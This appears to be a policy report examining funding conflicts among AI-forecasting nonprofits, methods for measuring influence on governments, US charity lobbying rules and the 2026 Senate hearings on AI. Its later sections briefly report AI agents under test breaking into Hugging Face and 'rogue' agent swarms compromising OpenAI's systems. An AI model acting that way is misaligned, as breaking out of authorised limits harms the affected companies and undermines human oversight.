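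Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. It seems to have kept that promise. *Epoch impact report 2025* states that OpenAI commissioned Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems, and that Epoch AI holds back 20 of them (40%, compared with 17% of the original 300). Epoch AI now also lists its larger engagements with companies, but still doesn't disclose what they pay.

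### Investments in AI companies

Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, and Moskovitz was a major investor in it. The Washington Examiner reported that in 2025 Moskovitz moved his stake, by then worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He can no longer profit from it personally, but the charity will have more to give away if Anthropic becomes more valuable, so the charity's staff still have some reason to want the company to do well.

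Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and later directed its AI strategy. He is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her, according to a disclosure in METR's *Holden Karnofsky*. He also commented on drafts of *AI 2027*. Jonas Vollmer, the AI Futures Project's chief operating officer, helps manage Macroscopic Ventures, which is both a charitable foundation and a venture fund that invests in AI.

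Epoch AI invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares. It reasons that if AI advances quickly, its work will matter more and it will have more money to do it. This is a reasonable hedge for a charity, but it means that Epoch, which investors consult about AI, gains when AI shares rise.

It's hard to say which forecasts would serve these interests. A shareholder might welcome a prediction of imminent superintelligence because it makes AI companies look valuable, or fear it because it could frighten governments into stopping them. Plan A would presumably be terrible for Anthropic's shareholders, since the company would have to pause, publish its research and let competitors catch up. It therefore seems unlikely that Tallinn paid for Plan A to get a return on his investment. A financial motive is more plausible for milder proposals, such as compulsory testing, because a large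 company can afford to comply more easily than a small one.

### One small network

Several of the people involved have moved between AI developers, funders, research nonprofits and advocacy groups. Kokotajlo left OpenAI and founded a nonprofit that forecasts what such companies will do. His colleague Thomas Larsen worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and then founded an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy. Ajeya Cotra moved from Open Philanthropy to METR. Joe Carlsmith explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic to help design the character of its models. Both Cotra and Carlsmith reviewed *AI 2027*.

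Jason Matheny founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, worked in the Biden White House and now runs RAND. Sarma and colleagues thank Kokotajlo and Cotra for feedback on RAND's review, which discusses the forecasts of both. They also thank Arvind Narayanan, who thinks AI is a normal technology, so not everyone they consulted expects AGI soon. *AI 2027* had hostile readers too, including Marcus.

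Some of the evaluators in Tallinn's 2025 round also knew the applicants well. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had commented on *AI 2027* before they helped assess its makers for a grant. Familiarity can help an evaluator judge the work, and there is no clear sign of favouritism in the published figures. Bourgon and his colleague Nate Soares were in a group of six evaluators that recommended only $46,000 for their institute, while evaluators in another group recommended the remaining $1.56 million.

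These ties make agreement between organisations less informative. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, whose list of low-regret policies includes verification technology, reviewed *AI 2027*. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, contributed early ideas to the scenario and wrote an alternative branch of it. The three groups' writers had been talking to one another for at least a year, so an official who sees all three groups recommend verification could overestimate how independently they reached the idea.

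Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. If ten forecasters are each typically wrong by ten years and their errors are independent, many of the errors cancel out, and their average will typically be wrong by only about three years. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average will typically be wrong by more than seven years. Adding a thousand more forecasters from the same network would barely help, because averaging doesn't remove the errors they share.

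### The charge against the donors

The best-known version of the complaint comes from Ted Cruz, a Republican senator. In letters to federal agencies in 2024, he wrote of "reasonable concerns" that AI fellows, recruited under a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities and think tanks, were shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders. He accused large AI companies of "advancing their own anti-competitive agenda" from inside the government, and named Moskovitz. Between 2019 and 2021, Open Philanthropy gave $97 million to Matheny's centre at Georgetown, which had almost no other funding. After Matheny entered the White House, he used the same law to recruit Ben Buchanan from the centre to work on AI policy. Buchanan helped design the limits on chip exports to China.

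Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to the President and senior White House staff. He added that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper's best evidence of a benefit to Anthropic is a 2025 letter in which the company asked Trump to keep the export controls. Anthropic wrote it more than two years after the first controls, so it shows that the company liked the policy but is weak evidence of why the government adopted it. The newspaper concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them.

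Cruz was attacking a university centre, but Tallinn's grants make a similar complaint possible about forecasters. In a single round he supported people who forecast AGI, people who recommend policy and people who train journalists to report on both:

| Recipient | Recommended in 2025 | Work |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $2.035 million | Forecasts, scenarios and policy recommendations |
| AI Policy Institute | $1.635 million | Opinion polls and policy advocacy |
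| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $1.607 million | Proposals for an international halt |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1.311 million | Runs LessWrong and built the *AI 2027* website |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $783,000 | Training and grants for journalists |
| METR | $548,000 | Measurements of AI capabilities |

Recipients had to raise matching donations to receive some of these amounts. A legislator could read a forecast, a poll and a newspaper article that all supported the same conclusion without realising that one man had helped pay for all three.

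The usual reply is that the AI industry has far more money, which is true. The whole 2025 round came to $34.3 million, about as much as the leading AI company took in every 15 hours at the end of that year. Revenue isn't a lobbying budget, but the companies could outspend these donors many times over if they chose to. This is evidence against the claim that donors dominate the debate, but it doesn't address Cruz's view that the donors are working for the industry.

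A better reply to concerns about donor influence is that readers can check the work. The AI Futures Project published the code behind *AI 2027*, and titotal criticised the model in detail without needing to know who had funded it. If a donor had bought an earlier date, anyone could find the assumption behind it in the code. Readers can check less of METR's report on Anthropic, because the company redacted most of the important evidence. Checking published work also can't reveal which studies were never done because no donor wanted to fund them.

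### What the money changes

Plenty of evidence shows that money affects which questions people study. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $2.74 million specifically to track data centres, and OpenAI paid for Epoch's mathematics problems. Scott Alexander, who rewrites drafts for the AI Futures Project but isn't an employee, was encouraged by the American reception of *AI 2027*. His grants programme then gave $30,000 to Bengusu Ozcan, whose team at the Centre for Future Generations was writing similar scenarios for European officials. In 2025, 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

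Funders who choose the questions have influence even if every answer is honest. *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from the European campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AGI and superintelligence get too much attention while existing models already need urgent regulation. AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but objects to treating AGI as the only thing worth discussing. It doesn't blame donors, but a fund that spends most of its money on one subject will tend to produce more reports on that subject, and officials have limited time to read.

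There is much less evidence that funding changes the forecasts. No donor is publicly known to have asked one of these groups to alter a forecast. In the FrontierMath affair, OpenAI controlled when the public learned that it was a funder. That was bad, but Epoch AI remained free to test OpenAI's models and publish the results. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later during 2025, the year it received its largest known grant, and then earlier in 2026. Tallinn's fund has also supported organisations that disagree, including RAND, whose review endorses no date.

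Donors can influence forecasts without pressuring anyone, by funding people who already agree with them. Someone who expects AGI in 2090 is unlikely to found a nonprofit to prepare governments for it, or to impress grant evaluators who think it may arrive within five years. If the AI Futures Project concluded that AGI was 60 years away, it would struggle to explain why it needed $2 million now. So even if every forecaster is sincere, those with funding would, on average, forecast earlier dates than equally well-informed people without it.

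The Forecasting Research Institute could look for this effect by asking the experts on its panel who pays for their work and comparing forecasts by funding source. If people with AI safety funding gave earlier dates, that wouldn't prove the money had changed their minds, because they might have sought the funding after reaching that view. But officials would at least know how much of the alarm came from people the donors had chosen.

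## How influence can be measured

A donor who has given the AI Futures Project $2 million may reasonably ask what it achieved. The project can report how many people read *AI 2027* and which officials came to its exercises, but the donor wants to know its counterfactual influence, which is the difference between what decision-makers did and what they would have done without the project's work. This influence can only be estimated, because nobody can observe what they would have done.

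### Five levels of influence

An official can read a report without changing her mind, or change her mind without changing what her government does. Suppose a nonprofit urges governments to develop equipment for monitoring AI chips. Its report could have influence at five levels:

| Level | What happens | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | An official reads the report or attends a briefing | Attendance lists, downloads, her own account |
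| Changed belief | She thinks differently about the subject | Her views before and after, and those of similar people who never saw the report |
| Changed agenda | Her department starts work on something it had ignored | Dated agendas, hearings and staff assignments |
| Changed decision | The government adopts, alters or drops a policy | Drafts and internal messages that show why, and what it would otherwise have done |
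| Changed outcome | The policy makes a difference in the world | Results, compared with an estimate of what would have happened without the policy |

An official can skip some of these levels. She might support the equipment because her minister told her to, or get the idea from an aide and never learn where it came from.

Page views, press mentions and meetings are evidence only of exposure. A page view from a student counts the same as one from a senator's adviser, and a newspaper article shows only that an editor expected readers to be interested. A meeting is somewhat better evidence because officials are busy, but an official may agree to one out of politeness, or to hear the case for a policy she intends to oppose. Some advocates of forecasting publish forecasts and hope that officials will use them, an approach that fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* calls the "Field of Dreams theory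 of change".

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, measured exposure unusually well. They worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office a message. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of a man because of facial recognition. Others offered expert information, and a control message only described the think tank. Compared with the control, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%.

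Stories did at least as well as facts on a technical subject, which is encouraging for people who write scenarios. But *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) defines engagement as clicking on a link, or registering for or attending a webinar. The increases are also relative. If, hypothetically, five offices in 100 responded to the control message, fewer than seven would have responded to a story.

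Measuring influence at the highest level has its own difficulty, because a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If governments slow AI development because of a forecast that superintelligence will arrive in 2027, the forecast will be wrong partly because governments acted on it. Sarma and colleagues list this effect, known as reflexivity, among the limitations of current forecasting methods. If superintelligence does not arrive in 2027, a successful warning could look much the same as a false alarm unless somebody had recorded what governments did in response.

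### Surveys before and after an event

A simple way to study beliefs is to ask people the same questions before and after an event. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, did this at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about the danger of superintelligence. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys.

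These 89 people estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people raising their estimates, six lowering them, and 54 leaving them unchanged. Newcomers' estimates changed most, with nine of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject raising theirs and none lowering them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and the other eight didn't change theirs.

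The median rose from 50% to 70%, a much larger change than the six-point rise in the mean. But respondents chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move from the midpoint of one range to the midpoint of the next. A few respondents near the middle of the group can cause a jump of that size.

The study had no control group, and the second survey came straight after a talk by one of the researchers. Some respondents may have given the answer they thought he wanted, although the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people took the first survey but not the second. If many of them left because the talk failed to persuade them, the result overstates the talk's effect. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later, so it isn't known whether the rise lasted.

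People who run tabletop exercises could use the same method and avoid some of these problems cheaply. If more officials apply than there are places, the organisers can assign places by lottery, survey the winners and losers, and survey both groups again three months later.

### Experiments on readers

Drawing lots to decide who takes part in an exercise turns a survey into a randomised experiment. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in everything except whether they took part, so a later difference between them is probably due to the exercise.

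In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment of this kind on AI timelines, randomly assigning 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to threaten a wide range of jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth read no date. According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase worry about job loss. Nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three groups given a date were more concerned about technological unemployment than the fourth group, but their policy preferences did not differ.

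UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reported that only the 2060 forecast caused a statistically significant increase in people's worry about losing their jobs. The researchers suggested that people may have found that forecast more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. The result does not show that distant dates alarm people more than near ones, because two almost equal effects can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for statistical significance.

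This experiment is the best available evidence on whether the date in a forecast affects the public, and it suggests that the date alone changes people's views on policy very little. But the participants read only short passages about jobs, so the experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of reading *AI 2027* or playing in a tabletop exercise.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested the effect of longer arguments on 111 AI experts, each randomly assigned one of four readings. One was an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that AGI could arrive by about 2027. Another, included for comparison, was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI. Before reading, 42% of the experts agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Their answers afterwards trended slightly towards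 more concern, but Field couldn't show that any reading had an effect. Only 87 experts continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the study would probably have missed anything but a large effect.

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a still smaller experiment, on 42 members of a Telegram channel for LessWrong readers. About half imagined being a US president who learns of a Chinese AI breakthrough, and everyone then estimated the chance of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries. The results tentatively suggest that imagining the scenario raised the estimates. People who follow an AI safety forum are also a poor guide to how a diplomat would react.

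### Experiments on officials

No published experiment seems to have tested how AGI timelines affect officials. The best evidence on how officials respond to research comes from a study of tax letters in Brazil.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment run with an association of Brazilian municipalities. Of the 1,818 mayors due to attend the association's convention, the researchers invited 881, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, they asked local officials whether their municipality was sending such letters. In the control group, 32% of municipalities were. Attending the session raised the probability of sending them by ten percentage points.

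Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, and younger and better-educated mayors were more likely to, so comparing those who attended with those who stayed away would have been misleading. Because the researchers chose at random whom to invite, they could compare all the invited mayors with all the others. If an invitation had no effect on mayors who ignored it, each invitation raised the chance of adoption by about four points (0.379 × 10). A nonprofit that reports only on the officials who accepted its invitations leaves out the comparison between everyone invited and everyone else.

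The study is impressive because it measured what governments did, more than a year later. But reminder letters are cheap, and several experiments had already shown that they work. A pause in AI development would be far more expensive, and nobody can test one in a trial. Hjort and colleagues leave open whether information would change harder and more expensive policies. They also acknowledge that a simple recommendation without evidence might have worked just as well.

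In a separate experiment, 764 municipal officials were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36, on average, to see the result of a study of early childhood programmes. On average, they changed their beliefs when they saw one, although about a quarter didn't change them at all. *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee 2021) found something similar in a national survey of local and state policymakers in the US, who moved towards the expert evidence on three policy debates whether or not it suited their party. This suggests that officials don't listen only to what they want to hear. But Lee used established findings, and AGI forecasters have nothing comparable, since experts disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

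Officials may also get more from an explanation than from a predicted date. *Can policymakers trust forecasters?*, from the Institute for Progress, quotes the superforecaster Michael Story, who recalled that Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, had found qualitative accounts of what was happening in the pandemic among the most useful material he received. One adviser's preference is weak evidence, but it fits these groups' decision to turn their forecasts into scenarios.

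A forecasting nonprofit could test the influence of its own briefings. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Adam Zelizer describes briefing about 75 legislators in a Southern state, each on four bills picked at random from a list of 16. For each legislator, the other 12 bills served as the comparison. A nonprofit with time to visit only 40 of 80 offices could choose the 40 at random and later compare how many legislators in each group sponsored the bills it supported. The result would be less clear if briefed legislators passed on what they had heard to colleagues in the other group. The method also can't measure influence on the largest decisions, because there is only one president, who can't be both briefed and not briefed.

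### Citations and borrowed wording

Officials and their staff often borrow words from the reports they read, so a researcher can search public documents for a nonprofit's name, figures and phrases. Unusual details are good evidence of influence. If a government paper stated that inspectors could find 98.5% of the world's existing AI chips, its drafters had almost certainly read Plan A or something that quoted it. A general call for "verification" would be much weaker evidence, because the Institute for Progress and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also recommend it. Copied mistakes are even better evidence than unusual details, because two people rarely make the same odd mistake independently.

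Comparing versions of a document can also reveal influence. If a bill had no section on chip monitoring in March, the nonprofit briefed the committee's staff in April, and the May draft contained two of the nonprofit's sentences, the nonprofit very probably supplied the text. This is evidence that it influenced the bill's wording, but it may not have influenced the committee's decision. The committee could have decided in February to regulate chips and then looked for someone who had already drafted the details.

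Citation counts can overstate or understate a group's influence. A document may cite a report only to reject it, or to support a policy that ministers had already chosen. A private briefing may persuade an official without ever being cited, and some officials would rather not be seen quoting an advocacy group. Citation counts will therefore tend to make groups that mainly advise in private look less influential than groups that publish a lot.

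### Process tracing, with an example

Researchers can use process tracing to study influence on a single decision. They ask how likely each piece of evidence would be if a causal claim about that decision were true, and how likely if it were false. Evidence that would be about equally likely either way barely helps them judge the claim.

Suppose a nonprofit claims that its report changed an official's position on monitoring AI chips. The numbers here are invented. Before looking at any evidence, a researcher gives the claim a 30% chance of being true. Then the official praises the report in a speech. The researcher thinks the official was 90% likely to do this if the report had changed her position and 40% likely if it hadn't, because she might well cite a report that supported a view she already held.

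In 100 such cases, the report would change the official's position in 30, and she would mention it publicly in 27 of those. She would also mention it in 28 of the 70 cases where it didn't change her position. Of the 55 public mentions, 27 would therefore follow a real change. The speech raises the probability that the report changed her position from 30% to about 49%, so the claim is still slightly more likely to be false than true.

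Now the researcher looks for something better. Each row of the table starts again from 49%.

| Evidence found after the speech | Likelihood if the report changed her position | Likelihood if it didn't | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her department's next draft adopts the report's unusual wording | 30% | 10% | 74% |
| In a private memo, she tells a colleague that the report changed her mind | 40% | 4% | 91% |
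| An older memo shows that she held the same position before the report came out | 2% | 30% | 6% |

The private memo is much stronger evidence than the speech, even though an official is much less likely to write one. The memo is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, whereas the speech is only 2.25 times as likely. The official had good reasons to be gracious in public, but little reason to flatter the nonprofit in a note she never expected it to see.

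Finding both the memo and the borrowed wording would raise the probability to 97%, provided that the two were independent. If the same aide drafted both documents, the second would add little evidence. If the researcher reads all the official's files and finds no memo, the probability falls from 49% to 38%, but it stays at 49% if she isn't allowed to see them.

The starting estimate of 30% doesn't come from the method, and people will disagree about it. After the same speech, someone who started at 5% would reach only 11%, and someone who started at 60% would reach 77%. They can still see where they disagree and which document would bring their estimates closer together.

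### Who gets the credit

People who study think tanks have struggled with these questions for decades. Donald Abelson, a political scientist, warned in *Do Think Tanks Matter?* (2002) that media attention and appearances before legislators show how visible a think tank is, but don't show that it changed a policy. Visible groups also have an incentive to present visibility as influence when they write to their donors.

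Several groups usually push for the same policy, which makes it hard to measure the influence of any one of them. Suppose three nonprofits recommend chip monitoring and the government adopts it. If any one of them would have been enough to persuade the government, removing one would have changed nothing, so none had counterfactual influence by itself, even though together they caused the policy. If the government needed to hear from all three, each can truthfully say that the policy would have failed without it, and a donor who adds up their claims will count one policy three times. It is often more sensible to ask what the nonprofits achieved together, and then whether adding another would have helped.

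Officials also cite research that supports what they already believe. The sociologist Carol Weiss described this in 1979 as using research as ammunition. She thought research more often worked by slowly changing how officials understood a problem, until they could no longer say which study had given them an idea. This influence may be large, but it will mostly not show up in citation counts or interviews.

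Organisations also choose which stories to tell about themselves. If a nonprofit briefs 50 officials and changes nobody's mind, but each official has a 40% chance of mentioning its report anyway, it can expect 20 quotations for its annual report. Gruetzemacher and colleagues repeat the account that Shell used scenarios to do much better than other oil companies in the 1973 oil crisis. This is the most famous success in scenario planning, but it deserves some caution because it became well known through articles by Pierre Wack, who had led Shell's scenario work.

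Long delays make influence harder to measure. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon described problems, policy ideas and politics as three streams that run largely independently. Specialists may work on an idea for years while politicians ignore it. Then a disaster draws attention to a problem, or an election brings in people who care about it, and for a short time someone can offer the old idea as a response to the new concern. Kingdon called this opening a policy window. Kokotajlo's hope that a frightened president will turn to something like Plan A depends on such a window.

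If Kingdon is right, a report that seems to have failed three years after publication could still influence policy in year ten. But a nonprofit with no influence can also say every year that the window hasn't opened yet. Its claim would be more convincing if it said in advance what kind of event it was waiting for and what it expected officials to do then. In the meantime, an evaluator can check whether the idea is ready for use, for instance whether a draft law exists and whether anyone in government knows about it.

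### Dark Winter

Researchers could apply these methods to a real case, the Dark Winter exercise of 22 and 23 June 2001, in which 12 current and former senior officials played members of the US National Security Council during a smallpox attack. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president. The scenario began with 3,000 infected people, according to *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response*, published by CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota. The country had 12 million doses of vaccine for 280 million people. The doses ran out, crowds fought over them, and the epidemic was still growing when the exercise ended.

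Lakoff explains in *Unprepared* that the designers of the exercise wanted senior officials to take biological weapons more seriously, and that no decision open to the players could have averted the disaster. To set the rate of infection, the designers studied 34 European outbreaks and based theirs on one in Yugoslavia in 1972. They chose it because it would produce a cascading crisis, rather than because its rate was the most likely.

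There is good evidence of exposure to Dark Winter. More than 100 observers watched it, and the organisers later briefed Vice President Dick Cheney, Homeland Security Secretary Tom Ridge and leading members of Congress. There is also fair evidence of changed beliefs. Players testified to Congress about how unprepared they had felt, and a committee chairman who watched the video said it had made him anxious. Lakoff concludes that the exercise convinced its players and later audiences that the government urgently needed to plan for a biological emergency. He adds that biodefence spending grew rapidly in the following years, and that some of the money went to a nationwide programme of public health exercises that RAND ran.

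The boldest claim comes from Pitt Med, the magazine of the University of Pittsburgh's medical school. It reported that the government ordered new vaccine within a week of the September 2001 briefing to Cheney, and that the country later had 300 million doses. The report appeared in a profile of Tara O'Toole, who had just moved to the university. She had helped design the exercise and was one of those who briefed Cheney, so the account comes largely from the organisers' side.

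The timing is consistent with the claim, but also with other explanations. The briefing came just after the attacks of 11 September, when officials would have been looking for any way to protect the country from terrorists. Cheney had asked for the briefing, so he was probably already worried. Government biodefence experts had agreed at a 1999 meeting that smallpox was the main biological threat to address. On the other hand, Pitt Med reports that few people had heard of Dark Winter before September, and that most of those who had were not very alarmed, even though Nunn had testified about it in July.

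This looks very much like one of Kingdon's policy windows. The exercise alone seems to have led to little spending during the summer, and the attacks alone would not have given officials a reason to buy smallpox vaccine in particular. Dark Winter probably helped turn a general fear of terrorism into a vaccine order, or at least sped up the order. Dated procurement records could test this. The exercise deserves much less credit if officials had drafted a similar order in August than if they wrote the first draft after the briefing.

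Evidence that an exercise influenced policy does not show that the outcome was good. No smallpox attack has occurred, so nobody knows how many lives the vaccine would have saved. Barrett later objected that Dark Winter concentrated on emergency vaccination and alleged Iraqi weapons, and largely ignored why the Yugoslav outbreak had been so severe. Kosovan Albanians were socially marginalised and had relatively little public health infrastructure. An official who learned about epidemics from Dark Winter might have drawn the wrong lesson, buying vaccine and neglecting clinics.

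### Questions to ask about a claim of influence

- Which of the five levels does the claim concern, and does the evidence reach that level?
- What did the official think, or the draft say, before the report came out?
- How likely would the same evidence be if the report had changed nothing?
- Who else was recommending the same policy?
- What would the government probably have done anyway, and how much later?
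- Who is making the claim, and how many failed attempts have they left out?
- Has anyone checked again after a year or more?
- If the policy did change, did it help?

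## Influence on governments

The forecasters have clearly reached officials, but it is much harder to find a decision they changed. By December 2026 the US vice president had read *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo had given his forecast to a Senate subcommittee, and a British government institute was measuring AI in much the same way as METR. Yet no government had agreed to delay superintelligence, and President Trump had called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

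### Routes to an official

Invited testimony is the easiest route of influence to study, because the forecaster's claims and the legislators' reactions are on the public record. But the committee chooses its witnesses, and its chair may already have a bill in mind.

Private briefings leave less of a record, but an official may learn more from one because she can ask basic questions without looking foolish on television. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September 2026. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the planned speakers as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and METR's Ajeya Cotra. Cotra had investigated a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code.

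Tabletop exercises take time, so busy officials often send their staff instead. A small nonprofit can use newspapers and podcasts to reach people it would never get to meet.

Fellowships, the route Ted Cruz complained about, work more slowly. Programmes such as TechCongress and the Horizon Institute for Public Service place people with technical knowledge in congressional offices or federal agencies. A fellow who has read a forecast can put it in a memo or a draft bill without citing it, so fellowships could have a large but almost invisible influence.

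### What US charity law allows

Most of the American groups are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which lets donors deduct their gifts. Such a charity may not support or oppose a candidate for office, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of its work. Because "substantial" is vague, most charities can choose to follow a spending limit instead. The limit is 20% of the first $500,000 a charity spends in a year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year could spend $250,000 of it on lobbying. At most a quarter of that, $62,500, could go toward urging the public to press legislators about a bill.

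Much of what forecasters do doesn't count towards the limit. Under these rules, a charity lobbies a legislator directly when it expresses a view to her on a specific piece of legislation. Telling her that AI might automate AI research by 2028 is not lobbying. Two exceptions go further:

- **Nonpartisan analysis.** A charity can publish a study that supports or opposes a bill if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. It can't send the study only to people on one side, or use it to urge readers to contact their legislators. "Nonpartisan" here doesn't mean neutral.
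- **Requested advice.** A charity can advise a committee that asks for help in writing, and can give its opinion of a bill if the committee wants one. The request has to come from the committee or another official body, not from one member, and the answer has to be available to all the members.

An invitation to testify normally meets the second test. Kokotajlo could therefore recommend policies to a Senate subcommittee without using any of his organisation's lobbying allowance. If he sent one senator an unrequested email in support of a particular bill, the cost would probably count against that allowance.

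The rules also let charities promote Plan A. A treaty that needs the Senate's consent counts as legislation only once the president's representatives start negotiating it, so a charity can argue for a deal with China for years before its work becomes lobbying. A group that wants to lobby more can set up a separate organisation, whose donors get no tax deduction. As a result, a forecasting charity that reports almost no lobbying may still have a lot of contact with Congress.

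### The vice president reads *AI 2027*

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance said on a podcast that he had read *AI 2027*. The host, *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, had interviewed Kokotajlo on the show shortly before. Douthat asked Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans could then end up at the mercy of Chinese AI.

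When Douthat brought up the idea of a pause, the vice president said he was unsure about it. Supporters of *AI 2027* can cite this as a sign that he took the idea seriously, and his reply resembles the reasoning of the committee in the scenario's race ending. But US officials had worried about Chinese technology for a decade, so he might well have given the same answer without reading *AI 2027*.

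The administration's later decisions don't suggest that the scenario changed its policy. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In *AI 2027*, China's main handicap is a shortage of computing power. An official who concluded from the story that America must win the race would have wanted to keep the chips from China, and one who concluded that both countries must slow down would have wanted something in return. None of the approved chips had shipped by May 2026, and Nvidia later said it had halted the shipments.

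Vance seemed content with the policy. America Magazine (2026) reported that in May 2026, a year after the interview, he said the administration had "the right balance" between safety and innovation but would have to keep working on it. By July, Axios described the administration as having only just come around to the idea of AI safety. A year is a long time for a scenario to take effect, and many other people had talked to the White House in the meantime. The interview is good evidence that *AI 2027* reached Vance but only weak evidence that it changed his beliefs.

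### Kokotajlo's two requests

*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the Senate hearing of 30 September 2026 was about "rogue AI", with the attack on Hugging Face as its main example. Kokotajlo, one of several witnesses, told the senators that if companies automated AI research, people would become like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would depend on the AIs to explain what was going on. He then asked for two things.

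Kokotajlo's first request was for much more transparency. He said that several swarms of agents had gone rogue and at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's own systems, but that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one incident and had given it six days on site. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaur escapes.

Second, he asked that companies use less of their computing power for AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs for it, and gave 10% as an example of a lower share. The rest could go to customers and safety research. He also told the senators that they could check whether companies had kept a promise to slow down by looking at whether progress towards automated research had slowed.

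Cutting the share of a company's computing power used for research from 50% to 10% would leave its researchers with a fifth of what they had, but that amount would grow with the company's total. If the total tripled every year (an invented rate), the researchers would have as much as before in about 18 months. A government that wanted a longer delay would need to keep lowering the share or limit the total.

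The senators mostly discussed other things. Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman, wanted companies to pay for the damage their agents cause. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence and complained about executives who talked about the end of the world while avoiding blame. Joni Ernst, another Republican, said that China wouldn't pause if America did, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, had a similar worry. Ruben Gallego, also a Democrat, was more sceptical and asked why China's government, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let AI agents run wild. His question helps Kokotajlo's case more than any other remark Liu reports from the senators, because a slowdown is easier to defend if China has its own reasons to want one.

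### What followed the hearing

Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Kokotajlo had spoken at a hearing the day before, but Hawley had outlined his plan in the *Washington Post* a day before that. The bill includes neither of Kokotajlo's requests. It would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that their agents could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. The AI Futures Project has argued that the threat of a lawsuit would do little to restrain a company in a close race to superintelligence.

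Most of the other proposals also came before the testimony:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| July | Members of the House introduce the FRONTIER Act | Audits and transparency reports from AI developers |
| 23 July | Members of the House introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Companies must be able to shut down their systems |
| 3 September | Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill | A permanent ban on superintelligence |
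| 9 September | Members of the House announce the Stop Rogue AI Act | Guidelines for finding and controlling AI agents |
| 29 September | Hawley's article | Liability for harm by AI agents |
| 30 September | Kokotajlo testifies | Transparency, and less computing power for AI research |
| 1 October | Hawley and Murphy announce their bill | Liability for hacking by AI agents |
| November | Representative Lori Trahan reworks the FRONTIER Act | Adds disclosure and audits of AI that helps build AI |

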